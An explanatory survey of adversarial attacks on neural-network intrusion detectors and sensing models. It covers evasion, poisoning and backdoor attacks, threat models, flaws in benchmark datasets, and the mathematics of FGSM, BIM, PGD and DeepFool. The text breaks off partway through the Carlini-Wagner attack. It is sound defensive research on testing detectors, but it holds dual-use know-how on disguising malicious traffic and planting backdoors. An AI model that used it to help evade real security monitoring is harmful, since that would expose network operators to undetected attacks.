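# Adversarial attacks on feedforward, convolutional and recurrent networks used for intrusion detection and sensing

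## Neural network detectors and the ways they are attacked

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors a network or a single computer and flags activity that looks malicious. Older systems compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns from known attacks. Signatures raise few false alarms but go out of date quickly and miss new attacks, as Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. Researchers have therefore turned to machine learning, where a model learns from examples to separate benign from malicious traffic.

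Much of this work uses neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output agrees with the labels on the training examples. The resulting detectors can be very accurate on ordinary test data, but an attacker can deliberately cause errors by disguising traffic or tampering with the training examples. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks.

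### From packets to a verdict

In a slow denial-of-service (DoS) attack, an attacker opens connections to a web server and starts a request on each one but never finishes it. The attacker keeps the server waiting by sending another small fragment of each request at intervals, for example every ten seconds. Enough of these connections at once will exhaust the server.

Encryption, privacy rules and the volume of traffic push operators towards detectors that read summaries of traffic instead of the contents of every packet, as El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*. The usual summary is the flow record, which describes a flow, the set of packets that two endpoints exchange under one protocol and one pair of ports. CICFlowMeter, a widely used program for building flow records, opens a flow at the first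 packet that belongs to no existing flow and closes it when the connection appears to end or a timeout expires. The timeout was 120 seconds for the dataset that Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*.

Suppose the attacking machine sends two packets to set up the connection and then ten fragments of a request, the first at once and the last ninety seconds later. CICFlowMeter turns this into one row of numerical features: twelve forward packets, a duration of ninety seconds, a mean gap of about 8.2 seconds between forward packets, a small maximum packet length, and dozens of other statistics. The features do not include the text of the request.

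Address and timestamp columns have to be removed before training because they would let a model learn which laboratory machine launched the attacks and when. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, dropped such columns and those that never vary, which left 82 numeric features, and rescaled these so that large values would not outweigh small ones.

The network gives the row a score, and the detector flags the flow if the score exceeds a threshold. Zaro set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of known benign flows, so about one benign flow in a hundred sets off an alarm. An attacker only needs to bring a malicious flow's score just under the threshold, even if the flow still does not look typical of benign traffic.

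### How each type of network reads the connection

A feedforward network takes the row as a fixed-length list. Each layer computes

h = φ(Wx + b)

where x is the list of inputs, W the weights, b a set of offsets and φ the non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Every output depends on every input. The order of the columns makes no difference as long as it never changes, and the network has no notion of time beyond what the statistics already contain: it receives the mean gap of 8.2 seconds, not the sequence of gaps. Papers also call this design a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an artificial neural network (ANN) or a deep neural network (DNN).

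A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters along its input. For a filter three values wide, the output at position i is

hᵢ = φ(w₁xᵢ + w₂xᵢ₊₁ + w₃xᵢ₊₂ + b)

with the same three weights at every position. This suits images, where neighbouring pixels belong together. Zaro's CNN runs its filters along the row of flow features, where the neighbours are whatever columns the exporting program happened to put side by side. El Mahdaouy and colleagues make a related point about temporal convolutional networks: despite the name, most of those in flow-based detection still classify one flow at a time and do not follow a sequence of flows.

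Other convolutional detectors take more structured input. LUCID, which detects distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, arranges each flow as a grid with packets along one side and features along the other. It takes ten features from each of the first n packets and pads short flows with zeros. A filter moving across this grid can respond to several small packets in a row, a pattern that the averages in a flow record obscure. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) re-examines LUCID. Some designs lay out raw packet bytes in the same way.

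A recurrent network (RNN) reads the connection packet by packet and carries a state forward:

hₜ = φ(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ describes the current packet, hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous one, and U holds the weights that connect the old state to the new. After the seventh fragment of the slow attack, the state reflects seven small packets and the long waits between them. The sequence can also consist of whole flows, which helps detect attacks spread over many connections.

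Simple recurrent networks learn poorly from long sequences because the training signal shrinks at each step backwards. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) reduces this problem by adding a separate memory and three gates. Each gate is a small layer that takes the current input and the previous state and produces values between zero and one. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate sets how much new information is added, and the output gate sets how much of the memory passes into the state sent to the next step and the next layer. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a lighter version with two gates and no separate memory. Some papers report results for bidirectional models, which read the sequence from both ends. El Mahdaouy and colleagues class these as offline tools because a live detector cannot read packets that have not arrived yet.

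In sensing, the same kinds of network take physical signals as input instead of traffic, such as samples from a radio receiver, radar returns, or pressure and temperature readings from an industrial plant. An attacker's changes must still work after passing through the air or the electronics, or remain consistent with the physics of the plant.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains AI 100-2, a standard vocabulary for attacks on such models. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its 2025 edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), divides the life of a predictive model into a training stage, when the model learns, and a deployment stage, when it classifies new inputs.

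Evasion attacks take place during deployment, when the model is already trained, and change only its input. In the slow DoS attack, the attacker could pad the fragments or vary the gaps until the score drops below the threshold, while still keeping the server waiting. A disguise is useless if it stops the attack from working, so what the attacker may know and change is a large question of its own.

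In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training by inserting or altering examples, changing their labels, or tampering with the model's parameters directly. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning that degrades the whole model from targeted poisoning, which aims to change its output for a few chosen inputs. They give an example from industrial control, where operators often retrain plant detectors on recent data because normal readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can train the detector to accept them, so that it misses a later attack.

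In a backdoor attack, a form of poisoning, the attacker adds training examples that carry a trigger, such as an unusual combination of packet sizes, and the label "benign". After deployment, the attacker adds the same trigger to malicious traffic so that the detector classifies it as benign. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, though an attacker who controls the training code can also plant one. The detector performs normally on traffic without the trigger, so a good score on a clean test set is not evidence that it has no backdoor.

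The work needed to test a detector depends on the stage the attack targets. An evasion test can start from the trained model, but a poisoning test requires retraining the model on corrupted data, usually several times.

An evasive flow is a known attack modified to avoid detection, while a novel attack comes from a family the detector has not trained on. Papers sometimes use one to stand in for the other, but a detector can fail badly on new attacks that nobody has modified to evade it. Zaro's CNN detected 99.9% of flows from attack families it had trained on, but on average only 25.8% of unmodified flows from a family left out of training.

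Attackers outside the laboratory may not use mathematical optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. Researchers have also evaded deep learning detectors of malware traffic, which shows that the weakness exists but is much weaker evidence of how often criminals exploit it.

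### Counting the errors

Most traffic is benign, and this makes the commonest measure of performance close to useless. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, give the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign traffic, on a network with a hundred benign flows for every attack. With 100 attacks, the counts look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
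|---|---|---|
| Attack (100 flows) | 99 true positives | 1 false negative |
| Benign (10,000 flows) | 100 false positives | 9,900 true negatives |

Recall, also called the detection rate or true positive rate, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of benign flows that raise one, and precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. A detector that flags 99 of 100 attacks and 100 of 10,000 benign flows has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, but its precision is 99 out of 199, so about half of the alarms an analyst receives are false.

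Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. For this detector it is 9,999 out of 10,100, or exactly 99%. A program that never raises an alarm gets 10,000 right, so its accuracy is slightly higher.

If the attacker disguises all 100 malicious flows and 60 get through, recall falls from 99% to 40%. Accuracy falls only from 99% to 98.4%, which few readers of a results table would notice. A robustness claim should therefore state recall at a fixed false positive rate, before and after the attack. If the threshold changes between measurements, the two recalls are not comparable.

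Attack success rate is the share of attempts that the detector misclassifies as the attacker wants. In the example it is 60 out of 100. Some papers exclude flows that the detector missed before any disguise, which gives 59 out of 99 if the one original miss still gets through. The two rates are close here, but they can differ widely for a weak detector. Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, that had an overall accuracy of 0.99 but a recall of only 0.45 on botnet traffic. An attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 55% against that class if every miss counted, and zero if only new misses counted.

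### The data behind the results

Studies in this field repeatedly use four public datasets, all of which have faults that can distort results. Goldschmidt and Chudá explain that most public datasets come from laboratory testbeds because real traffic is confidential and hard to label.

NSL-KDD, from 2009, is the oldest of these datasets. It reworks data derived from traffic produced in the late 1990s for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Flood and colleagues left NSL-KDD out of their audit because researchers have long known that the DARPA data is faulty. Its attacks are also more than 25 years old.

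The 2015 UNSW-NB15 dataset mixes attacks from a hardware traffic generator with benign traffic from a test network. It has 49 features, including two labels, which its makers extracted with Argus and Bro (now Zeek), according to *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024). Flood and colleagues found that the protocol and the time-to-live value, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel, separate benign from malicious traffic with 98% accuracy on their own. Neither has any apparent connection with how the attacks work.

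A flaw like this makes attacks, as well as detectors, look better than they are. Flood and colleagues compared a published gradient-based evasion method with a crude substitute that set those giveaway features to benign-looking values. The substitute succeeded every time against every model they tried. The published method succeeded every time against the network whose gradients it used, but in only 16.6% of cases against decision trees. A high attack success rate on UNSW-NB15 may therefore show little more than that the attack changed the giveaway features.

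CIC-IDS-2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, holds five days of traffic. Engelen and colleagues examined the packets to find the causes of its problems. CICFlowMeter closed a flow when one side signalled that it had finished sending, although a TCP connection lasts until both sides have done so. The leftover packets became separate flows with the original label. These flows made up 25.9% of the dataset, and a random forest learned to recognise them by quirks of the attack tools. The labels also depended only on the addresses and the time window, so failed connections with no malicious content counted as attacks. After Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows and set aside the empty ones, the web brute-force class shrank from 1,507 flows to 151. Recall on botnet traffic rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while overall accuracy stayed at 0.99.

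The attacks in CIC-IDS-2017 are also too uniform to be a good test of architecture. All of its DoS attacks hit the same default web page, so the server's replies are nearly the same size, and that size never occurs in the benign traffic. LUCID reached an accuracy of 0.997 on this traffic, but Flood and colleagues matched it with a random forest that used three simple features. They claim only that these experiments fail to justify LUCID's complexity, not that it would do badly elsewhere.

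Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) extended the audit in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, and Zaro used their improved release. Even in that release, 384,774 of about 2.1 million flows were duplicates or had conflicting labels. Only 104 web attacks remained after cleaning, with 32 in each test set, so missing one more flow lowers recall on that class by about three percentage points. The split also affects the results, because a random one puts flows from the same attack session into both training and test sets. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the CNN's recall on known attacks fell from 99.9% to 96.2%, and its false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.6%.

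CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is the larger successor to the 2017 dataset, with about 500 hosts instead of 14. Engelen and colleagues found errors in its flow construction as well. *NetSentry* (2022) adds that its FTP brute-force and slow HTTP attacks were recorded incorrectly and contain only packets that open or reset a connection, though a similar slow attack, Slowloris, is present. The dataset's attacks also fall into short time windows, so a detector can identify them by timestamp. Flood and colleagues reran CADE, a method for spotting unfamiliar attacks, with and without the timestamp column. On the original data, removing the column lowered CADE's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.9999 to 0.0537 for infiltration attacks. On corrected data without the timestamp, the infiltration score recovered to 0.9964, but the score for SSH password guessing dropped to zero.

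## Setting out what the attacker knows and can change

Before running an attack, a tester has to decide what the attacker wants, what they can find out about the detector, and what they can change. Researchers call these decisions the threat model. Two studies of attacks on the same network, using the same data, can report very different success rates only because their threat models differ.

A threat model should state the attacker's goal, even when it seems obvious. An intruder wants malicious traffic to pass as benign, but many attack algorithms search for any change of verdict, in either direction. Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, ran seven such algorithms on malicious flows against a small feedforward network. One was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input value by the same small amount, in whichever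 direction raises the model's error. FGSM cut the detection rate from 88.01% to 11.99% on UNSW-NB15 and from 74.20% to 25.80% on NSL-KDD.

Each pair adds up to exactly 100%. This would happen if the attack reversed every verdict, so that flows the detector had originally missed were now detected. A real attacker would leave those flows alone. If this reading is right, the network was even weaker than it appears from the results, and such an attacker would have got nearly everything through.

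The attacker's goal may also need a safety margin. In *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs*, Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2019) aim to make the detector classify the altered flow as benign with 55% confidence, because random network delays between attacker and victim could push a borderline flow back over the threshold.

### How much the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate how each input affects the model's score. A black-box attacker can at most send traffic and observe the result. Grey-box access falls between the two, and its definition varies from paper to paper.

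Papers use "grey-box" and "black-box" for different levels of attacker knowledge, so a reader has to check what the attacker could observe in each case. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras give their grey-box attacker the training data and a rough idea of the model's structure. Their black-box attacker has neither, but can send a flow, learn whether it got through, adjust it and try again. In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe a grey-box attacker who knows which features the detector computes but never sees a verdict. Their black-box attacker may not even know the features. Zaro uses "black-box" for an attack that reads the detector's numerical score after every query, which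 is more than an outsider would normally see.

Whether an attacker gets any feedback depends on the deployment. In a web flood, an example from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker can see from the server's response that a request arrived. This works against a detector that blocks traffic. If the detector only sends alarms to an analyst, the server responds whether or not there was an alarm, so the attacker learns nothing from the response.

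White-box tests are right for estimating the worst case. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) assume perfect knowledge so that secrecy doesn't make a defence look stronger. Black-box tests are closer to the likely case, because outsiders rarely have a copy of the model. But their results hold only as long as the attacker doesn't learn how the detector works, and Han and colleagues note that the features these detectors use are often public.

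A test that gives the attacker full knowledge of the model can still miss the worst case. Zaro attacked a CNN with projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box method that repeats small FGSM-like steps, and with a black-box search that changes one feature at a time and keeps whatever lowers the score. With the same limit on each change, the CNN still detected 97.0% of flows under the white-box attack but only 90.9% under the black-box search, though the search used a smaller sample of flows. A successful attack shows only that the detector is at least that weak, since other attacks may have failed because they were poor.

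A tester needs an exact method to show that no evasion exists. Zaro used one on two tree-based models, turning the search for an evasion into an optimisation problem that a solver could resolve for nearly every flow. At one of the budgets tested, the solver proved that at least 99.8% of the sampled flows had no evasive version. The proof covers only the features Zaro allowed to change and how far each could change. Han and colleagues think proofs of this kind require too much computation for practical systems.

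### From a list of numbers back to packets

Researchers call the numbers that a flow-based detector reads the feature space, and the real traffic the problem space. Pierazzi and colleagues write the step between them as a feature mapping φ, which turns a real object z into a list of numbers x:

φ(z) = x

A feature-space attack adds a perturbation δ directly to the feature vector x. A problem-space attack makes a series of real changes T to the original object z, and the detector then receives φ(T(z)). The difference hardly matters for images, because an attacker can set every pixel independently, but it matters a great deal for traffic, because φ has no inverse. Different packet sequences can produce the same statistics, and some lists of statistics match no sequence.

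The slow DoS attack from earlier sends twelve forward packets over ninety seconds, so the eleven gaps between them average about 8.2 seconds. Suppose a feature-space attack finds that a mean gap of 7.5 seconds would bring the score under the threshold with every other feature unchanged. No such flow can exist, because eleven gaps with that mean last 82.5 seconds, not ninety.

The attacker could send a thirteenth packet, which gives twelve gaps with a mean of exactly 7.5 seconds. But this also changes the packet count, the number of bytes and the packet rate. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features, η, so the detector actually receives

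φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The side effects may raise the score or lower it, and the attacker usually cannot calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four requirements for a problem-space attack. The first is that the attacker can make the necessary transformations. In the slow DoS attack, the attacker can pad, delay or add fragments but cannot rewrite the server's replies. The altered attack must also preserve the original's semantics, meaning that it still does what it was meant to do. Pierazzi and colleagues check this with a set of tests that the original and the altered object must both pass. For the slow DoS attack, the obvious test is whether the server still runs out of connections.

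The altered object must also be plausible to a person who inspects it. Checking this is hard to automate and often needs human judges. Finally, the change must be robust to preprocessing, meaning that it survives ordinary handling before the object reaches the model. For example, compression can remove a disguise from an image, and a firewall that drops malformed packets could remove one from traffic.

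These requirements make an attack harder but not impossible. Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack on an Android malware detector to meet all four, and it produced each evasive app in a few minutes on average. This does not show that traffic is equally easy to disguise, because in software an attacker can add code that never interferes with the malicious part.

### Two published rule sets

Many traffic studies never produce a packet. They change the features and apply rules that are meant to keep the result realistic.

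Zhang and colleagues allow changes to 22 features of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that they describe as time-based. The list covers the gaps between packets in each direction, the active and idle periods, and average numbers of bytes and packets. They then apply four rules:

- No feature may change by more than 20%.
- The mean plus or minus the standard deviation must stay between the minimum and the maximum.
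- Every value must keep its sign.
- If the standard deviation is zero, the related mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation must all stay as they are.

A flow that breaks any of these counts as a failed attempt. Under these rules, their attacks succeeded in up to 35.7% of cases.

The four rules allow some impossible flows. If an attack lowers the mean forward gap of the slow DoS flow by a tenth, to about 7.4 seconds, the eleven gaps add up to only 81 seconds. The packet rate is not among the 22 features, so it still corresponds to a flow of ninety seconds, and none of the rules detects the contradiction. The 22 features also include the gaps between packets from the server, which the attacker can influence but not set. Zaro leaves server responses unchanged for this reason, although some of the 42 features in that study are totals that depend partly on them.

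Taken literally, the second rule also rejects real traffic. In the slow DoS flow, two gaps are close to zero and nine last ten seconds. The standard deviation is about four seconds, so the mean plus the standard deviation is about 12.2 seconds. This exceeds the maximum of ten, so the unaltered flow would fail the test.

Hartl and colleagues study a recurrent network that reads packets one at a time, so they can set limits on changes to individual packets. An attacker may change only packet lengths and the delays between packets. Both may only increase, because a smaller packet would carry less information and a shorter delay could imply that data travelled faster than is physically possible. The attacker may alter only the packets it sends. The study treats botnet and backdoor traffic separately, since there the attacker controls the whole exchange.

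With these rules, a tester can turn an altered sequence back into packets much more easily than a list of averages, and the study still found evasive versions of about 80% of attack samples. But the rules are only approximate. They forbid shorter delays, even though a slow DoS attacker could safely send a fragment after eight seconds instead of ten. Hartl and colleagues banned all shorter delays because working out when one is legitimate would be complicated. The rules also set no upper limit on delays, although Han and colleagues point out that waiting too long makes a connection time out. A slow DoS attack fails if it loses its connections, even if the detector misses it.

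### What ε means in real units

Other feature-space tests rely mainly on one number, the perturbation budget ε, which is the largest change allowed to any input value. How large a change ε allows in the original units depends on how the tester scaled the inputs.

Many detectors read standardised features. For each feature, the tester subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ:

s = (x − μ) / σ

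A change of ε in s is therefore a change of εσ in the original value. If the mean gap between packets has a standard deviation of 2 seconds, ε = 0.1 allows a change of 0.2 seconds, which an attacker could manage. If a count of TCP flags, the one-bit signals in a packet's header, has a standard deviation of 0.3, the same ε allows a change of 0.03 of a flag, which is impossible because a packet can't carry a fraction of a flag.

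Rounding does not fix the test. The test allows a change of 0.03, which nobody can make and which rounds to zero. An attacker might be able to make the smallest real change, one whole flag, but the test excludes it because it is about 3.3 standard deviations, far over the budget.

FGSM makes this worse because it moves each feature by the full ε without regard to the others. Suppose a flow has a mean gap of 9.9 seconds and a maximum gap of 10.0, and both features have a standard deviation of 2 seconds. At ε = 0.1, FGSM might raise the mean to 10.1 and lower the maximum to 9.8, giving the detector a mean larger than the maximum.

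How much a given ε lets an attacker change a feature depends on how the data were scaled. Merzouk scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.1 is a tenth of the feature's range. For a duration that ran from zero to one hour, that would be six minutes. Zaro took logarithms before standardising, so a change of ε multiplies the original value by some factor. At ε = 0.2 the median factor across the 42 features was 1.9, and the middle half lay between 1.4 and 2.8. Zaro considers this feasible for an attacker who controls packet sizes and sending rates. At ε = 0.5 the median factor was 5.0, and Zaro treats that budget as a stress test, not a realistic attack.

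Two studies that report results at ε = 0.1 may therefore have tested attackers of very different strength. Han and colleagues instead limit how many packets the attacker adds for each original one and how much longer the altered attack takes, both of which an operator can judge directly.

### The dispute over feature-space tests

elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, used FGSM on standardised flow features, with ε up to 0.1, to compare feedforward networks of different depths. They argue that every change to real traffic ends up as a change to the features, so a feature-space test inherently covers problem-space attacks. Elsewhere in the paper they accept that altered traffic must respect protocols and the links between features, but their description of the attack includes no such limits.

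Their premise is right, and Pierazzi and colleagues prove a careful version of it. A problem-space attack on an object can exist only if a feature-space attack on it exists within constraints that reflect realistic objects. They also show that the feature-space attack is not enough by itself, but would be if the attacker also had real transformations that could produce every permitted change to the features. Such transformations exist for pixels but not for flow statistics, as the eleven gaps show.

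Tests that alter a detector's input features, rather than the traffic itself, cover real attacks only if they search every change that real traffic could produce. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, so it doesn't search all of these changes, and a budget of 0.1 standard deviations excludes an attacker who doubles the delay between packets. A detector that resists FGSM at this budget could therefore still miss altered traffic. Failing the test may not show a real weakness either, because the altered features could describe flows that nobody can send.

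Merzouk measured how common impossible flows are in adversarial examples made from NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CIDDS-001. The study counted three kinds of error: values outside the range in the data, fractions in yes-or-no features, and flows that belong to several exclusive categories, such as TCP and UDP at once. On all three datasets, every flow produced by FGSM and two other algorithms that spread small changes over nearly every feature had all three errors. One algorithm gave a packet a time-to-live value of 474, although the field cannot hold more than 255. FGSM produced a connection lasting −22 seconds.

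The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changed only about two features per flow, did better but not well. At most 6.52% of its flows had a value out of range, but on UNSW-NB15, 68.32% had a fractional value in a yes-or-no feature.

The out-of-range counts probably overstate the problem. Merzouk ran the attacks without clipping, the usual step that forces values back into range. The permitted range was also just the range in the test data, so a value outside it could be new rather than impossible. A fractional value for a binary flag, or a flow marked as both TCP and UDP, is still invalid. A flow that passes all three checks can also be invalid if its features contradict each other. Merzouk describes this fourth problem but did not count it because nobody has a full list of the relations that must hold between features.

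Han and colleagues argue for a similar conclusion, calling feature-space attacks impractical because an attacker cannot easily derive traffic from the altered features.

Feature-space success rates can overestimate or underestimate the danger of an attack. Pierazzi and colleagues show that fitting the strongest possible feature-space attack to a real object cannot make it stronger. If the attack only just crosses the threshold, however, the side effects of fitting it can help or hurt. A test with a weak algorithm or a small ε can therefore underestimate the danger. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites this work as the explanation for a systematic overestimate, but the result is narrower than that.

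Zaro tested whether the attacks succeeded because they produced impossible flows. Every clean flow satisfied eight arithmetic relations, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. After an attack, an average of 74% to 93% of flows broke a given relation, depending on the attack and its budget. Zaro then repeated the main attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. Under the black-box search at ε = 0.5, the CNN's detection rate rose from 18.7% to 20.7%, well within the variation between runs. At budgets up to 0.2, the worst result improved from 90.9% to 94.3% for the CNN but fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for a transformer.

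Most of the original flows were impossible, but the attacks did not depend on that. This is good evidence against dismissing every feature-space result, though getting eight relations right does not guarantee that a matching packet sequence exists. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also recalculates features that depend on one another. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) defends constrained feature-space changes as an established approximation, but acknowledges that they may not correspond to traffic an attacker could send. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, calls such results a weakness of the model without claiming that every altered flow could exist, which is about as much as a feature-space success can support.

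| Test | If it finds an evasion | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Change features freely within ε | The model can be fooled, perhaps only by flows that cannot exist | Little, because the algorithm may be weak or real changes may exceed ε |
| Change features under traffic rules | A real evasion is more plausible, but nobody has produced the packets | Slightly more, if the rules allow what a real attacker can do |
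| Search every permitted feature change exactly | An evasive list of features exists | No real evasion exists within those limits |
| Change packets and recompute the features | Real traffic evades the detector, provided the attack still works | The changes tried were not enough, though others might be |

Han and colleagues carried out the packet-level test. Their method first finds a list of features that a stand-in model classifies as benign, then searches for changes that bring the traffic's features close to that list. The search keeps every original packet in order, but it can change their timing and add packets, within fixed limits on volume and delay. Against Kitsune, a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it, more than 97% of the malicious traffic evaded detection in half of the cases they tried.

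## Testing a feedforward network for evasion

A tester who has a feedforward detector's weights can calculate its gradient, a list of slopes showing how strongly each feature pushes the score up or down. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights so that errors shrink, while a gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input so that the error grows.

These attacks change features rather than packets, so they can produce impossible flows. But they take little compute, and the packet-level attack by Han and colleagues also begins by searching for evasive features.

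### A detector with two hidden units

Suppose a detector reads two scaled features, a and b, and has one hidden layer with two units:

h₁ = ReLU(2a + b − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(−a + 2b)

score = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the detector flags a flow as malicious if its score is positive. A flow with a = 0.5 and b = 0.7 gives h₁ = 0.7, h₂ = 0.9 and a score of 0.1, so the detector flags it.

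Both units are above zero here, so small changes have linear effects. Raising a increases h₁ by twice the change and decreases h₂ by the change, so the score has a slope of 1 in a. Raising b increases both units, and the score has a slope of 3 in b. The gradient of the score is therefore (1, 3). If an attacker lowers both features by 0.05, the score drops by 0.05 × (1 + 3) = 0.2, to −0.1, and the verdict flips.

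### One step: FGSM

That change is FGSM with ε = 0.05. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, define it as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. θ stands for the weights and y for the true label. For a malicious flow, the loss rises as the score falls. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every feature with a non-zero slope moves by exactly ε.

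FGSM changes each feature by at most ε to maximise the loss, assuming that the loss changes linearly with the input. The method is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

FGSM works because many small changes add up. If a linear model has n features and weights of average size m, FGSM shifts its output by εmn. With 78 features and ε = 0.1, that is 7.8m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the output by only about 0.9m if the weights were similar in size. Random noise is therefore a useful control. If it evades the detector about as often as FGSM does, the gradient isn't helping and the attack code may be broken.

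A tester should also check which formula the code uses, because some papers print FGSM without the sign function. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, does this, as do Debicha, Dricot and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*. Multiplying ε by the raw gradient is a different attack, and with ε = 0.05 in the two-unit example it would lower b by 0.15, three times the budget. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, lists this version separately as the fast gradient value method and notes that it does not limit the change to each input.

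### Many small steps: BIM and PGD

The straight-line assumption fails when a hidden unit switches off. Suppose the attacker can change only a. FGSM lowers a because the score's slope with respect to a is 1. With ε = 0.35, a falls to 0.15 and the score falls to its lowest point, −0.25. With ε = 0.7, a falls to −0.2, which is a legal value if the features are standardised. But h₁ stays at zero after it switches off while h₂ keeps growing, so the score rises back to 0.1 and the attack fails, although it succeeded with the smaller budget.

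The basic iterative method (BIM) avoids this by taking small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Clip pulls every feature back to within ε of its original value. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.7, BIM lowers a to 0.1, finds that the slope has reversed, and then moves back and forth between 0.1 and 0.2. The flow evades detection at both points.

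Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same kind of step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from the problem the attacker is trying to solve:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

L is again the loss, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. After each step, PGD moves the input to the nearest permitted point. If S only caps the change to each feature at ε, this is the same as BIM's clipping. In practice, PGD differs from BIM by starting from a random permitted point, and a tester usually runs it several times from different starting points. S can also include rules about traffic, provided the tester can calculate the nearest point that obeys them.

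Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from images, and the conjecture doesn't cover attacks that don't use gradients, such as the search that beat PGD in Zaro's tests on flow data.

Debicha and colleagues compared the three attacks on NSL-KDD, using a detector with two hidden layers of 512 units. Accuracy fell from 99.61% to 14.13% under FGSM and to 8.85% under BIM and PGD. Missed attacks and false alarms both lower accuracy. The test set contained 13,468 benign flows and 11,725 attacks, so even if every benign flow set off a false alarm, the detector missed at least 69% of the attacks under FGSM and 80% under BIM and PGD. The iterated methods were clearly stronger, but FGSM alone was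 enough to show that this detector was weak.

### The nearest evasion: DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

FGSM, BIM and PGD test whether a flow can evade detection within a fixed perturbation budget. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest change that alters the network's classification, so they give a distance for each flow instead of a pass or fail. This distance is usually the L₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the features.

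For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest route to the boundary is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies this formula to a network by using the gradient at the current point in place of w. It takes the step, recalculates, and repeats until the classification changes. It also lengthens the total change by 2%, because the steps tend to end exactly on the boundary.

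In the two-unit example, ‖w‖² is 1² + 3² = 10, so DeepFool changes a by −0.01 and b by −0.03. The L₂ length of this change is 0.032, compared with 0.035 for the smallest FGSM change that reaches the boundary. However, FGSM needs to move each feature by only 0.025, so its largest change to any one feature is smaller than DeepFool's 0.03.

The gap can be much wider on a real network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested a fully connected MNIST classifier and set ε for FGSM just high enough to fool it on 90% of images. The average FGSM change was 39% of the image's L₂ length, against 11% for DeepFool. The comparison favours DeepFool, since FGSM does not try to minimise the L₂ length of its changes. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change either, because it only takes the step that looks best at each iteration.

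The Carlini-Wagner attack comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Its L₂ version solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

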